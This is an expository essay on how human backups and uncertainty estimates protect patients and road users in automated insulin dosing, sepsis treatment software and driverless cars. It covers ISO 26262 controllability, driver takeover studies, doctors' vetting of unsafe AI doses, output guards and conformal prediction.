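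However, the anaesthetist stayed in the room throughout. The trial is evidence that the controller holds blood pressure steady while an expert stands by, but it gives no support for using the controller without one. The expert would also notice a sudden haemorrhage, which should not be treated mainly with more noradrenaline. The same limit applies to the evidence for the sedation systems that Festor and colleagues placed at Festor level 2.

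### Why sepsis is harder

All the systems above are designed to hold a target that a person has chosen. The AI Clinician, the sepsis software from Imperial College London, must instead work out from old hospital records which doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs give patients the best chance of living.

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which software looks for the actions that lead to the highest total reward and so learns a policy, or a rule for what to do in each situation. The 2018 version by Komorowski and colleagues divided each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour steps. At each step it sorted the patient into one of 750 states, based on measurements such as blood pressure and kidney function. It could then choose from 25 dose combinations, each pairing one of five fluid levels with one of five drug levels. The software received a reward if the patient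 survived for 90 days and a penalty if the patient died.

The value of an action *a* in a state *s* is then:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is any immediate reward, and P is the chance, estimated from the records, that the patient moves to state s′ next. The "max" is the value of the best action available in that next state, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight. The sum runs over all the states that might follow. Once the software has a value for every action in every state, it recommends the action with the highest value in the patient's current state.

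The arithmetic is standard, but the inputs are a problem. Festor and colleagues first point out that there is no agreed correct treatment. Large volumes of fluid may temporarily improve the heart's output but also make kidney failure more likely later. Good doctors disagree about the dose, so a designer can't just train the software to copy them. For insulin, by contrast, almost everyone accepts 70 to 180 mg/dL as a reasonable blood glucose range.

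Delayed effects are another difficulty. Blood pressure responds to a dose at once, but the kidneys may take hours or days, and whether the patient survives may not be known for weeks. If the designer rewards a quick rise in blood pressure, the software will learn to raise blood pressure, whether or not this helps the patient. If the reward is survival at 90 days, a patient who spends five days in intensive care provides 30 dosing decisions but only one outcome, and the software has to work out which decisions mattered. By contrast, an insulin controller can measure the effect of its dose within an hour or two.

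The most serious difficulty is that P comes from records of what doctors chose to do.

 

Suppose the records show 200 patients in the same state. Doctors gave 100 a large volume of fluid, and 40 died. They gave the other 100 a small volume, and 20 died. The small volume looks twice as safe, but the doctors may have given more fluid to patients who looked worse in ways the records do not capture, such as cold or mottled skin. In that case, the large volume may have made no difference, or even saved lives. More records of the same kind would not resolve the question.

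Researchers can't let software experiment with doses on people with sepsis, because some could die. Festor and colleagues add that no simulator is good enough to stand in for the patient. Rarely used doses can also look better than they are. If doctors gave an unusual combination to six patients and all six happened to live, its estimated value will be high, and the formula tends to choose combinations with high values.

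Later tests have not involved patients' drips. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a study that gave 40 doctors the software's advice in a simulated intensive care unit to find out what makes them trust or question it. The project also retrained the software with penalties for breaking experts' safety rules. The simulation can show whether doctors catch a bad suggestion, but only a trial in patients could show whether the good suggestions save lives.

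### Renewing a prescription and changing a dose

Two American programmes from 2026 are easy to confuse with closed-loop dosing. In Utah, a state pilot lets software from Doctronic renew certain existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. After an initial period of checks, a doctor no longer has to approve each renewal. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, has a programme to develop AI agents for people with cardiovascular disease that would, among other things, adjust their medication.

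Renewing a prescription keeps the drug and dose the same. A clinician has already judged that they suit the patient, and the software has to determine whether they still do. It can miss a change, such as failing kidneys or a new drug that interacts with the old one. Refusing a renewal may also harm the patient, for example if they run out of blood-pressure tablets.

When software changes a dose, it must predict the effect on the patient, and a person or device must then measure whether the prediction was right. For a heart-failure drug, this may mean checking blood pressure within days and doing a blood test a week or two later. If the patient skips the test, the software lacks the results it needs to determine what the new dose has done. Renewing a prescription leaves the dose unchanged, so a good record in renewals would be little evidence that the same software should adjust doses.

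### Who can step in, and how quickly

A sleeping person with an insulin pump is only nominally their own backup. If the alarm sounds at 70 mg/dL and glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, glucose will take 16 minutes to reach 54, the level that trials count as a serious low. That is ample time for someone who wakes up and has juice by the bed.

The software also controls glucose best at night. In the trial by Booijink and colleagues, the adolescents spent a median of 95% of the night in range on the Inreda AP, compared with 68% of the day. This is expected, since sleeping people do not eat or exercise. The user is therefore asleep when routine control least requires their help, but equipment faults such as a blocked tube can occur as easily at night as during the day.

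The same trial still relied heavily on people at night. It excluded anyone who had trouble seeing, hearing or feeling the alarms, was unwilling to act on them, had poor awareness of low glucose, or would be alone at night. Its excellent night-time results therefore apply only to people with someone else at home. It would be a mistake for a safety case to use them as evidence of what happens to an adult who lives alone and sleeps through the alarm.

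*Implementation of fully closed-loop insulin delivery for inpatients with diabetes* describes how a Cambridge teaching hospital trained its staff and then introduced an approved fully closed-loop system on its wards. A sleeping patient there has nurses nearby, but how soon one comes depends on how busy the ward is.

The table places each system on the Festor scale according to who is actually available, so the same pump appears more than once. The times are rough estimates.

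| System and setting | Festor level | Who can intervene | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insulin pump, hybrid or fully closed-loop, wearer awake | 3 | The wearer, with sugar or by removing the pump | Minutes |
| Same pump, wearer asleep, another person in the home gets the alarm | 3 | That person | Minutes, if they wake |
| Same pump, wearer asleep and alone | 3 in name, 4 if the alarm does not wake them | Nobody else | Perhaps not until morning |
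| Fully closed-loop insulin on a hospital ward | 3 | Nurses | Minutes, depending on staffing |
| d-Nav | 3 where no clinician approves each change | The patient before injecting, or a clinician who reviews the records | At the next injection, or days |
| Closed-loop sedation or blood-pressure control in surgery | 2 | The anaesthetist | Seconds |
| AI Clinician | 1 | The doctor, who decides whether to follow the advice | Before any dose |
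| Utah's prescription renewals | 3 after the initial checks | The pharmacist or the patient | Before the patient takes the drug |
| ARPA-H's cardiovascular agents | Depends on the final design | A clinician, if the design keeps one available | Not yet settled |

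## How much protection a human backup gives

Human backups for a car or a drug pump range from an anaesthetist at the bedside to someone asleep who may not hear the alarm. How much safety a system loses without them depends on how much harm they would have prevented. Car engineers have to estimate this for each hazard, because the estimate helps determine how reliable the car's parts need to be.

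### Controllability

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the faults that could hurt someone and give each one three ratings (Schildbach, 2018, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how well an average driver could avoid the harm.

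The sum of the three numbers determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, which has the strictest requirements. If the total is below 7, or any of the three numbers is zero, normal quality management is enough.

Suppose a fault pulls the steering to one side at ordinary road speeds. It could kill someone (S3), and the car is very often in traffic where that could happen (E4). The required integrity then depends entirely on the driver:

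| Could a driver avoid the harm? | Sum | Required integrity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0: yes, in general | Not used | No ASIL |
| C1: easily | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2: normally | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3: with difficulty or not at all | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

In the standard's guidance, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, C2 that at least 90% can, and C3 that fewer than 90% can.

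Hazards in a car with no driver are rated C3. Schildbach expects most hazards to be rated C3 at SAE level 3 and above, because the person in the car may be unable to drive. The rating changes most for faults that drivers handle almost without thinking. These are rated C0 and need no ASIL when someone is driving, but could need ASIL D in a driverless car.

The target for random hardware faults is 10 dangerous failures per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 at ASIL B. A fleet of 3,000 cars running around the clock would accumulate about 26 million hours a year. For each hazard, that fleet would average two or three dangerous failures a year at the ASIL B rate and about one every four years at the ASIL D rate.

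Carmakers assume that the driver will handle certain failures, and these assumptions are easy to overlook. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) list several in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, such as pressing hard on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, holding the car straight after a tyre bursts, or stopping by starlight when the headlights go out. A company that fits driving software to another manufacturer's car may never see the analysis that contains these assumptions. The problem applies more to Waymo's Jaguars than to Zoox's cars, because Zoox (2026) designs its vehicle from the ground up.

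The stricter ratings also affect parts that have nothing to do with automation. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), a paper from SAE International, describes suppliers' complaint that a component has to meet tougher requirements, and so costs more, when a carmaker puts it in a self-driving vehicle, even though it works and fails exactly as before.

### What replaces the driver and the nurse

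A driverless car meets the stricter requirements mainly through redundancy, meaning a second system can do the job if the first fails. Waymo lists a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop, a second steering motor with its own controllers and power supply, a second braking system, and separate collision-avoidance systems that can slow the car if the main system doesn't respond. According to the trade publication EVMagz, Zoox's car has two batteries and can still pull over if one fails.

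In an ordinary car, switching off a faulty system is often enough, because the driver can carry on without it. A driverless car needs a fail-operational design, which means that its steering and brakes keep working after a fault, at least until the car has stopped.

Redundancy works only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose each of two braking systems fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, far better than the ASIL D target. But if one failure in a hundred disables both systems, perhaps through a shared cable, the car will lose all its brakes about once in 10 million hours, ten times as often as the target allows.

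It is harder to provide an effective backup for software than for brakes. Schildbach cites research showing that separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes, so a second computer protects much better against a broken chip than against a programming error.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the driver's reaction with a measure of the car's fallback. This measure, called transferability, is the chance that the car detects a fault, starts its fallback and reaches a safe state before the fault causes harm. Engineers would have to state the conditions in which they measured it, because a car designed to pull over cannot do so where the shoulder is blocked. Under this scheme, if the evidence falls two classes short of what the design promises, the company must change the design or stop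 operating in those conditions. This seems more informative than rating almost every hazard C3, although it depends on companies testing the conditions in which their fallback works badly.

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A car whose parts all work as designed can still drive into something its software doesn't recognise, such as the heavy smoke that led to Zoox's recall. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. A human driver provides some protection against both malfunctions and unrecognised hazards, so duplicate brakes and steering replace only part of that protection.

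In drug dosing, the human backup is often a nurse who notices when something is wrong and steps in, for example by stopping a pump that starts to deliver ten times the usual dose. A hard dose limit can also stop such an overdose. A separate part of the pump blocks anything above a set amount per hour, whatever the dosing software requests. It has to be separate because the fault that caused the overdose could otherwise disable the limit too.

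The limit has to suit the patient. A person who needs 150 units of insulin a day, as some did in Insulet's study, uses about 6 units in an average hour, which is more than half the daily dose of someone who needs 10. A limit also doesn't protect against a dose that is too small, or an ordinary dose given at the wrong moment, such as 2 units when glucose is already falling fast.

An independent sensor covers some of those cases, because the pump can reduce the dose and sound an alarm when two sensors disagree. But sensors of the same type can be wrong together. Paracetamol, for example, raises the readings of some glucose sensors. And a good nurse notices things that neither sensor measures, like sweating, confusion, or a drip that has come out of the vein.

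### How well drivers take back control

All this engineering replaces a person whose performance varies widely. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, warn that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. The figure matches one of the two older experiments they cite, *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014).

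Merat and colleagues studied 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself along a motorway at up to 70 miles per hour. It handed back control every six minutes on one drive, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. The drivers took about 10 seconds to resume control. They then made exaggerated steering corrections for another 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds.

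The 35 seconds is therefore the time drivers took to steer steadily, not the time they took to respond. It is approximate because the researchers grouped their measurements into five-second blocks. The experiment shows that someone who has hold of the wheel may still drive badly for about a kilometre. It doesn't show that a driver needs 35 seconds to prevent a crash, because the drivers had no obstacle to avoid during these handovers.

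Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers regained control better when they could predict the handover, although the difference in how much the drivers drifted within the lane could be due to chance. If that conclusion is right, drivers would regain control least well in real emergencies, because nobody can predict them.

Other studies give much shorter times, partly because they measure something else. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. An average would hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. Some experiments allow much less time. In a Delft simulator study, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request came 7 seconds before the car would have crashed,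 or a little under 200 metres at the study's speed of 100 kilometres per hour.

*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of smells and sounds as reminders to take over, points out that a driver may touch the controls quickly but still coordinate the manoeuvre badly.

Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers on real roads taking over from SAE level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise at all times. From these they selected 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to the lane or following another car, and was not about to turn or change lanes.

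The study measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has 3 seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of those, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

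This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have slowed the car enough, and nobody knows what the system would have done if the driver had left it on. But these drivers were well placed to take over. They were supposed to be watching the road, and in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to act before the system disengaged. A person who had been reading would probably start later, when the gap was smaller.

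### Doctors shown unsafe doses

Doctors who review a dose before a patient receives it have more time to intervene than a driver does. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors use that time in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The team at Imperial College London, which includes developers of the AI Clinician, built a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, and a researcher playing the nurse.

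Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, then saw an AI suggestion and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the suggested dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written all the suggestions themselves. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

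The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe suggestions (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%). The paper's abstract gives 92%, which includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have stopped most of those doses. Under the car standard's thresholds, a hazard that people avert 83% of the time would be C3, the same class as one that nobody can avert, while a hazard averted 92% of the time would narrowly qualify as C2.

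The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe suggestions. A third of the suggestions in the simulation were unsafe, but a system fit for use would make far fewer unsafe ones. If 100 out of 10,000 suggestions were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop 83 of the unsafe ones and about 2,900 of the safe ones. Most of those 2,900 patients would come to no harm, because the doctor would give a reasonable dose instead. But if the AI's doses were better than the doctors', the patients would lose much of the benefit.

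In one unsafe case per doctor, the "nurse" tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe dose go ahead. Eye-tracking showed that doctors looked at the AI screen more when a suggestion was unsafe, but they paid no extra attention to its explanations and did not go back to the monitor or the chart to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a bad dose mainly because it was far from what they would have given.

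The 83% figure is optimistic for subtler errors because the doses were deliberately extreme. The doctors were also under no time pressure, and the researchers asked them about every dose. A doctor supervising a closed-loop system at Festor level 2 or 3 isn't asked about each dose and may be looking after someone else when the system gives a bad one.

The same experiment appears in several publications. A 2023 workshop paper, *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions*, already reported that doctors would stop most unsafe suggestions. A 2024 companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, adds that other intensive care doctors had tested the cases beforehand and agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. These papers should count as one piece of evidence because the results come from one simulation suite.

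### Why people make poor monitors

Hawkins and colleagues describe several weaknesses of human backups that these experiments only partly capture. Monitoring is dull, and people are bad at it, particularly when the system almost never needs them. If an automated car needs its driver once in every 1,000 hours, someone who drives for an hour a day would have to stay alert on every drive for almost three years to intervene once. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* cites evidence that long stretches of uneventful automated driving make people sleepier. Remote staff also may not receive all the information they need in time.

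People also lose skills that they don't use. An airline pilot has to keep up formal certification, but a driver who lets the car drive gets no practice and takes no test. The same is true of someone whose insulin pump breaks on holiday after calculating their doses for five years. People also usually have to take over when the task is hard, since systems tend to hand over in unusual conditions.

A person who misunderstands a safe system can make it dangerous. The pump in the earlier example gives no insulin at a glucose of 200 mg/dL because 2 units are still active. The wearer sees a high reading and a pump that seems to be doing nothing, but can't see why, so they inject another 2 units. With 4 units active and each unit lowering glucose by 50 mg/dL, their glucose is heading for zero, and they could be unconscious long before it gets there.

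Confusion over who is in control can cause trouble even when everyone understands the situation and each party acts sensibly on its own. If an anaesthetist injects a drug to raise blood pressure while an automated controller is increasing the noradrenaline infusion for the same reason, the patient gets two corrections for one problem. In a car, a driver may think the system is still steering after it has switched off, which leaves nobody in control.

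### Is a weak backup worse than none?

These weaknesses suggest an argument for removing a weak backup altogether:

1. A person who supervises a system that rarely fails will miss many of its failures.
2. Designers and regulators count on that person anyway, so they accept weaker protection in the machine.
3. The person adds new risks by overriding safe actions or taking over badly.
4. With nobody to count on, designers have to build the protection into the machine, where engineers can test it.
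5. So a system designed to run without a backup is safer than one with a weak backup.

The evidence for the first premise is good when people must keep watch for a long time, and weaker when they approve each action. Even when the doses were extreme and they were asked a direct question, the Imperial doctors still missed about one in six unsafe suggestions.

The second premise describes what can happen under ISO 26262. If a carmaker rates a hazard C1 when drivers' actual ability to control it warrants C3, the carmaker will build to ASIL B instead of ASIL D. Its target will then allow random hardware failures at ten times the rate it should, though its paperwork will appear to be in order.

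The fourth premise is the weakest. Removing the doctor creates the need for another independent check on the dose. Although engineers can build and test a second set of brakes, nobody knows how to build a check on sepsis doses that is as good as an experienced doctor, because experts don't agree on the right dose.

An imperfect check can also prevent a lot of harm if it is independent of the system. Suppose a system makes *p* dangerous errors in every 100,000 doses, a person catches a share *c* of them, and the person's own interventions cause *h* new ones. The total with the person is:

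*p* × (1 − *c*) + *h*

Without the person it is *p*, so the person is worth keeping as long as *p* × *c* is greater than *h*. If the system makes 10 dangerous errors, the person catches half, and their own mistakes add 1, the total falls from 10 to 6. In this example, a backup that misses half of all errors still reduces harm by 40%.

If the system improves until it makes 1 dangerous error per 100,000 doses, the same person prevents an average of 0.5 errors and still causes 1, so the total rises from 1 to 1.5. The person may also catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer and attention drifts. The case for removing a human backup gets stronger as the machine improves, but it also depends on *h*, which few studies measure.

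The share *c* has to be estimated from the failures that actually occur. A person with diabetes might respond to nine out of ten alarms on ordinary days but to none after an insulin overdose, when they are too confused to act. Averaging over all alarms would greatly overstate the protection that person provides.

The problem described in the second premise also has a simpler remedy than removing the person. Engineers can rate the hazard as though nobody were there, build the machine to that standard, and keep the person as an extra. This costs more, but it stops them from counting on the person during design, when false comfort does the most damage. The argument supports not relying on a weak backup much more strongly than it supports removing one.

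For a passenger in a fast-moving car, *c* is close to zero in a sudden emergency, and a grab at the wheel could easily cause a crash. According to Fortune (2026), NHTSA's Jonathan Morrison says that autonomous vehicles don't really need steering wheels, and that seems right for preventing collisions. A wheel would still help the police move a stopped car. An insulin pump's alarm is worth keeping even if it wakes the wearer only half the time. A wearer who does wake usually has time to drink some juice, which is unlikely to do much harm if the alarm was false.

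## How a system can tell that it is uncertain

An insulin pump's alarm can wake its wearer only if the software has detected that something is wrong. A driverless car can pull over before it gets into difficulty only if its data contains some sign of the difficulty. Engineers have several ways to make a system estimate how likely its outputs are to be wrong. These methods work much better when a new situation resembles the data used to develop the system.

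### Four different problems

More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness. Both differ from a broken sensor or a departure from the operating domain, and each of the four calls for a different response.

| Problem | Car | Drug dosing | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic uncertainty | The training data contain few overturned lorries | Doctors have rarely given this dose to patients like this one | More examples |
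| Irreducible randomness | A pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out | Two patients with the same measurements respond differently to the same dose | A wider safety margin |
| Sensor failure | Mud covers a camera | A glucose sensor reads too low | A second sensor of a different type |
| Leaving the operating domain | Rain becomes heavier than the design allows | The wearer becomes pregnant, and the pump's makers excluded pregnancy | Stopping, or switching to another treatment |

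These problems can occur separately. A car that strays onto an unapproved road may still drive on it without difficulty. A faulty sensor may produce ordinary-looking numbers, and a model trained on many such numbers will then give a confident answer.

The distinction between the first two also depends on what the system measures. Suppose two sepsis patients have identical records, but one recovers and the other dies. Nothing in the AI Clinician's data explains the difference, so it looks like chance, but a doctor at the bedside might have seen a warning sign that nobody recorded. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with the present measurements, and a designer who attributes too much to chance may stop looking for a measurement that would help.

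### Scores, disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest signal of uncertainty is a probability attached to each output. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that nine in ten of the objects a car labels "pedestrian, 90%" are pedestrians. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that using a fresh set of examples to rescale their scores largely corrects this.

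The correction can be accurate on average but wrong in conditions that matter. For example, a car might label 1,000 objects with 90% confidence and get 900 right, so its scores are perfectly calibrated overall. But if it got 855 of 900 right by day and 45 of 100 right at night, only 45% of its night-time labels were correct, despite the 90% confidence.

Another approach is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. If five models predict that a patient's glucose in an hour will be 108, 109, 110, 111 and 112 mg/dL, the data are probably enough to predict it well. If they predict 60, 95, 120, 150 and 175, the data are consistent with very different values, and the pump should not rely on the average of 120. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, 2021) used this approach for sepsis treatment.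 It trained each model on a different random sample of the same records, a method called bootstrapping.

Disagreement between the models is good evidence of a problem, but agreement is much weaker evidence that all is well, because the models learned from the same records and share the gaps and errors in them. For example, five models trained on the same biased hospital data may agree closely on a bad dose.

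A third method checks whether the input is unfamiliar, without looking at the output. A detector measures how far a new camera image or set of blood results is from the training data, and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold. Whether this works depends on how distance is measured. A patient's age, weight and blood pressure may each be ordinary but form a combination that no past patient had, and a detector that checks each number separately would miss this. Smoke may also look enough like fog or a grey wall that the detector doesn't flag it.

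Flags can also be too common to be useful. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is strange, and a detector flags 95% of those but also 1% of the ordinary ones. In 100,000 scenes it will flag 95 strange scenes and 999 ordinary ones, so more than nine flags in ten will be false. A higher threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more strange scenes. A robotaxi that stopped for every flag would itself be a hazard, so its designers have a strong incentive to raise the threshold.

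### Monitors that check the output

A monitor compares each output of the main software with rules, such as a maximum dose or a minimum distance from other vehicles, and blocks any output that breaks them. It doesn't need a measure of the software's confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI with simpler "guards" like this because classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of the critical parts, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. If a simple guard can prevent the harm, the safety case has to explain only the guard in full.

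A guard also needs information about the world. A dose limit needs only the requested dose and the clock, so engineers can build it without AI. A rule that a car must not drive into a person needs something to detect the person, which Bloomfield and Rushby concede is hard to do without AI. If the guard uses the same cameras and software as the main system, it will probably miss the same people. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and models, and layers of guards in which the last layer is conventional engineering.

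Zoox's cars have a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising people. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox disclosed that a stopped or very slow car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then set off. A separate system running in parallel detects impacts and notifies remote staff, and it can do this even when recognition has failed. But by then the car has already hit someone, and the system would not help a person who had simply fallen over next to the car.

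A team at Imperial College London defined five scenarios in which decisions about sepsis treatment are likely to be unsafe. According to the University of York, the team then counted how often the AI Clinician and human clinicians broke experts' safety rules. The version retrained with penalties was safer in those scenarios. The project used the rules to assess and train the software before use, but a hospital could also run them alongside it as a monitor. The monitor would catch a dose that no expert would give, but it could miss one that is wrong only for the particular patient.

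### Conformal prediction

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction gives a guarantee about how often the system will be wrong. It uses a model's past errors to set a margin around its next prediction, and it works with any model, including one whose inner workings nobody understands.

Suppose an insulin pump's software predicts glucose half an hour ahead. Its developers have 199 past cases that they did not use for training, and they want the actual glucose level to fall outside the prediction's margin of error no more than 5% of the time.

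1. For each past case, they calculate the gap between the predicted and the actual glucose, ignoring whether the prediction was too high or too low.
2. They sort the 199 gaps from smallest to largest.
3. They take the 190th smallest as the margin. Say it is 28 mg/dL.
4. When the software next predicts 120 mg/dL, it reports a range from 92 to 148.

The margin is set at the 190th error because the new case will have an error too, making 200 in all. If the new case is the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the order from smallest to largest. The chance that it falls in one of the first 190 places is 190 ÷ 200, or 95%. When it does, the error is no larger than the margin, so the true value lies inside the range.

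In general, with *n* past cases and a target error rate of *α*, the developers take the error in position *k*:

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

Here that is 200 × 0.95 = 190. The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the errors and however poor the model, though a poor model's larger past errors make the margin wider.

If software with a 5% error rate makes a prediction every five minutes, the true value will fall outside the predicted range for about 14 of its 288 predictions a day. To reach an error rate of 1 in 1,000, developers need at least 999 past cases, and with only 999 the margin is the largest error among them. For 1 in a million they need at least 999,999, so conformal prediction is not a practical way to reach the very low failure rates that ISO 26262 sets for hardware.

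The 95% is also an average over many possible sets of past cases. A developer who happens to draw 199 easy cases will get a margin that is too narrow. For most sets of 199, the true success rate is between about 92% and 98%.

### When the new case is different

The argument about the 200 places relies on exchangeability, which means that the 200 cases would be just as probable in any other order, so nothing distinguishes the new one. This assumption is weaker than full independence, but real systems routinely violate it.

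Consecutive readings, for example, make the margin unreliable. If the developers took 199 readings in a row from one person, they would cover less than 17 hours, perhaps a quiet day at a desk. The margin would be a poor guide to the same person's glucose during a run the next morning, and an even worse guide to somebody else's.

A new patient group makes the 95% figure more seriously wrong. Suppose the 199 cases came from adults, and a clinic then gives the pump to young children, whose glucose moves faster. If the errors follow a bell curve and are typically twice as large in children, the margin of 28 mg/dL will contain the true value only about 67% of the time. The software will still report the same margin as 95%, and nothing in its calculation would reveal the change, because it uses only the old errors.

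For a car, the new group could be a new type of road. Software may predict where nearby vehicles will be in one second and allow a margin for error calculated from driving on city streets. On a freeway at 65 miles per hour, a vehicle travels 29 metres in that second, so a small error in its estimated speed or direction makes the predicted position much less accurate than it would be in the city. The car would leave too little room until somebody recalculated the margin from freeway driving.

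Statisticians have two main fixes. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed one in 2019, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. If the adult data include some small, active people whose glucose behaves like a child's, the system's errors on them count for more. This works only if the developers know how the new group differs and some past cases resemble a child.

The other repair, from Gibbs and Candès in 2021, adjusts the margin as results come in. The software starts with a working error rate, *α*ₜ, and updates it after every prediction:

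*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ* × (*α* − error)

Here *α* is still the target, *γ* sets the speed of adjustment, and "error" is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 0.05 and *γ* of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which widens the next margin, and a success raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the margin slightly. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at one in twenty, even if conditions keep changing.

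This is an improvement because the long-run result no longer depends on exchangeability, but the misses can come in clusters. A car that has just joined a freeway may miss repeatedly in the first minutes, while its margin is still widening, and that is when a wide margin would be most useful.

The update also requires the software to check its predictions against outcomes. An insulin pump can do this within half an hour, and a car within about a second. A sepsis system that predicts survival at 90 days would have to treat many more patients before the outcomes showed that its margin was too narrow. The update counts only errors that the system can observe. If a car fails to detect a cyclist, it makes no prediction about the cyclist and records no error.

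### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty in sepsis

The original AI Clinician gives each dose a single value, its expected average reward, but two doses can have the same average for very different reasons. In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) trained a version that distinguishes these cases.

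Their software estimates a spread of possible outcomes for each dose, from bad to good. It also keeps many versions of the model, each consistent with the data, and compares their estimates. A simplified example with two versions and three outcomes shows how this works. The numbers are rewards, so higher is better.

| | Bad luck | Middling luck | Good luck | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
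| Dose 1, version A | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Dose 1, version B | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Dose 2, version A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Dose 2, version B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Both doses are worth 50 on average. The versions make the same predictions for dose 1, but its outcome depends heavily on chance. Chance doesn't affect the outcome of dose 2, but the versions make different predictions about what the dose does.

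The software measures epistemic uncertainty by taking the variance between versions in each column and averaging those variances, which gives 0 for dose 1 and 400 for dose 2. It measures irreducible randomness by averaging the versions in each column, then taking the variance of those averages, which gives 600 for dose 1 and 0 for dose 2.

The advice for dose 1 is as good as the data allow, but the patient needs close watching. A doctor should give the advice for dose 2 little weight.

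Festor and colleagues first tested the method on two toy problems where they knew the answer. In one, the software had to cross a seven-by-seven grid, and the researchers withheld almost all the training data about moves from the central square. The epistemic measure was high there, as it should have been. In the other, the software walked along a cliff edge, and at each step a wind had a 20% chance of pushing it over. The measure of randomness was highest far from the goal, where the wind had the most chances to push it off.

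They then applied it to intensive care patients' records. Epistemic uncertainty was mostly low in patient states that were common in the records, and high only in rarer ones.

That result is reassuring but limited, because a simple count of past patients would also have flagged the rare states. A harder test would check whether the doses with high uncertainty are the ones that turn out to be wrong, but nobody can do that from old records, for the same reasons that the doses are hard to learn. Festor and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept on a simplified model of the patient.

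The estimate also does not reflect the bias that arises when doctors give more fluid to patients who look sicker in ways the records omit. More records of the same kind would push the epistemic uncertainty towards zero, but the answer would still be wrong.

This matters because the paper suggests that clinicians could concentrate on the patients the AI is uncertain about and leave the others "under the care" of the AI. That would move the system from advice towards Festor level 3, and it would remove doctors from the cases where the software is confident but wrong. Doctors in the group's 2025 simulation paid no extra attention to the software's explanations when a dose was unsafe, so a confidence score on the screen might not help much.

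### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

Conformal prediction and related methods measure uncertainty about an answer. A system also has to detect when it is outside the conditions in which its answers were tested. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive itself only on motorways. If an accident diverts traffic onto a minor road, the car has to detect that it has left its operating domain, even though it is still following the vehicle in front.

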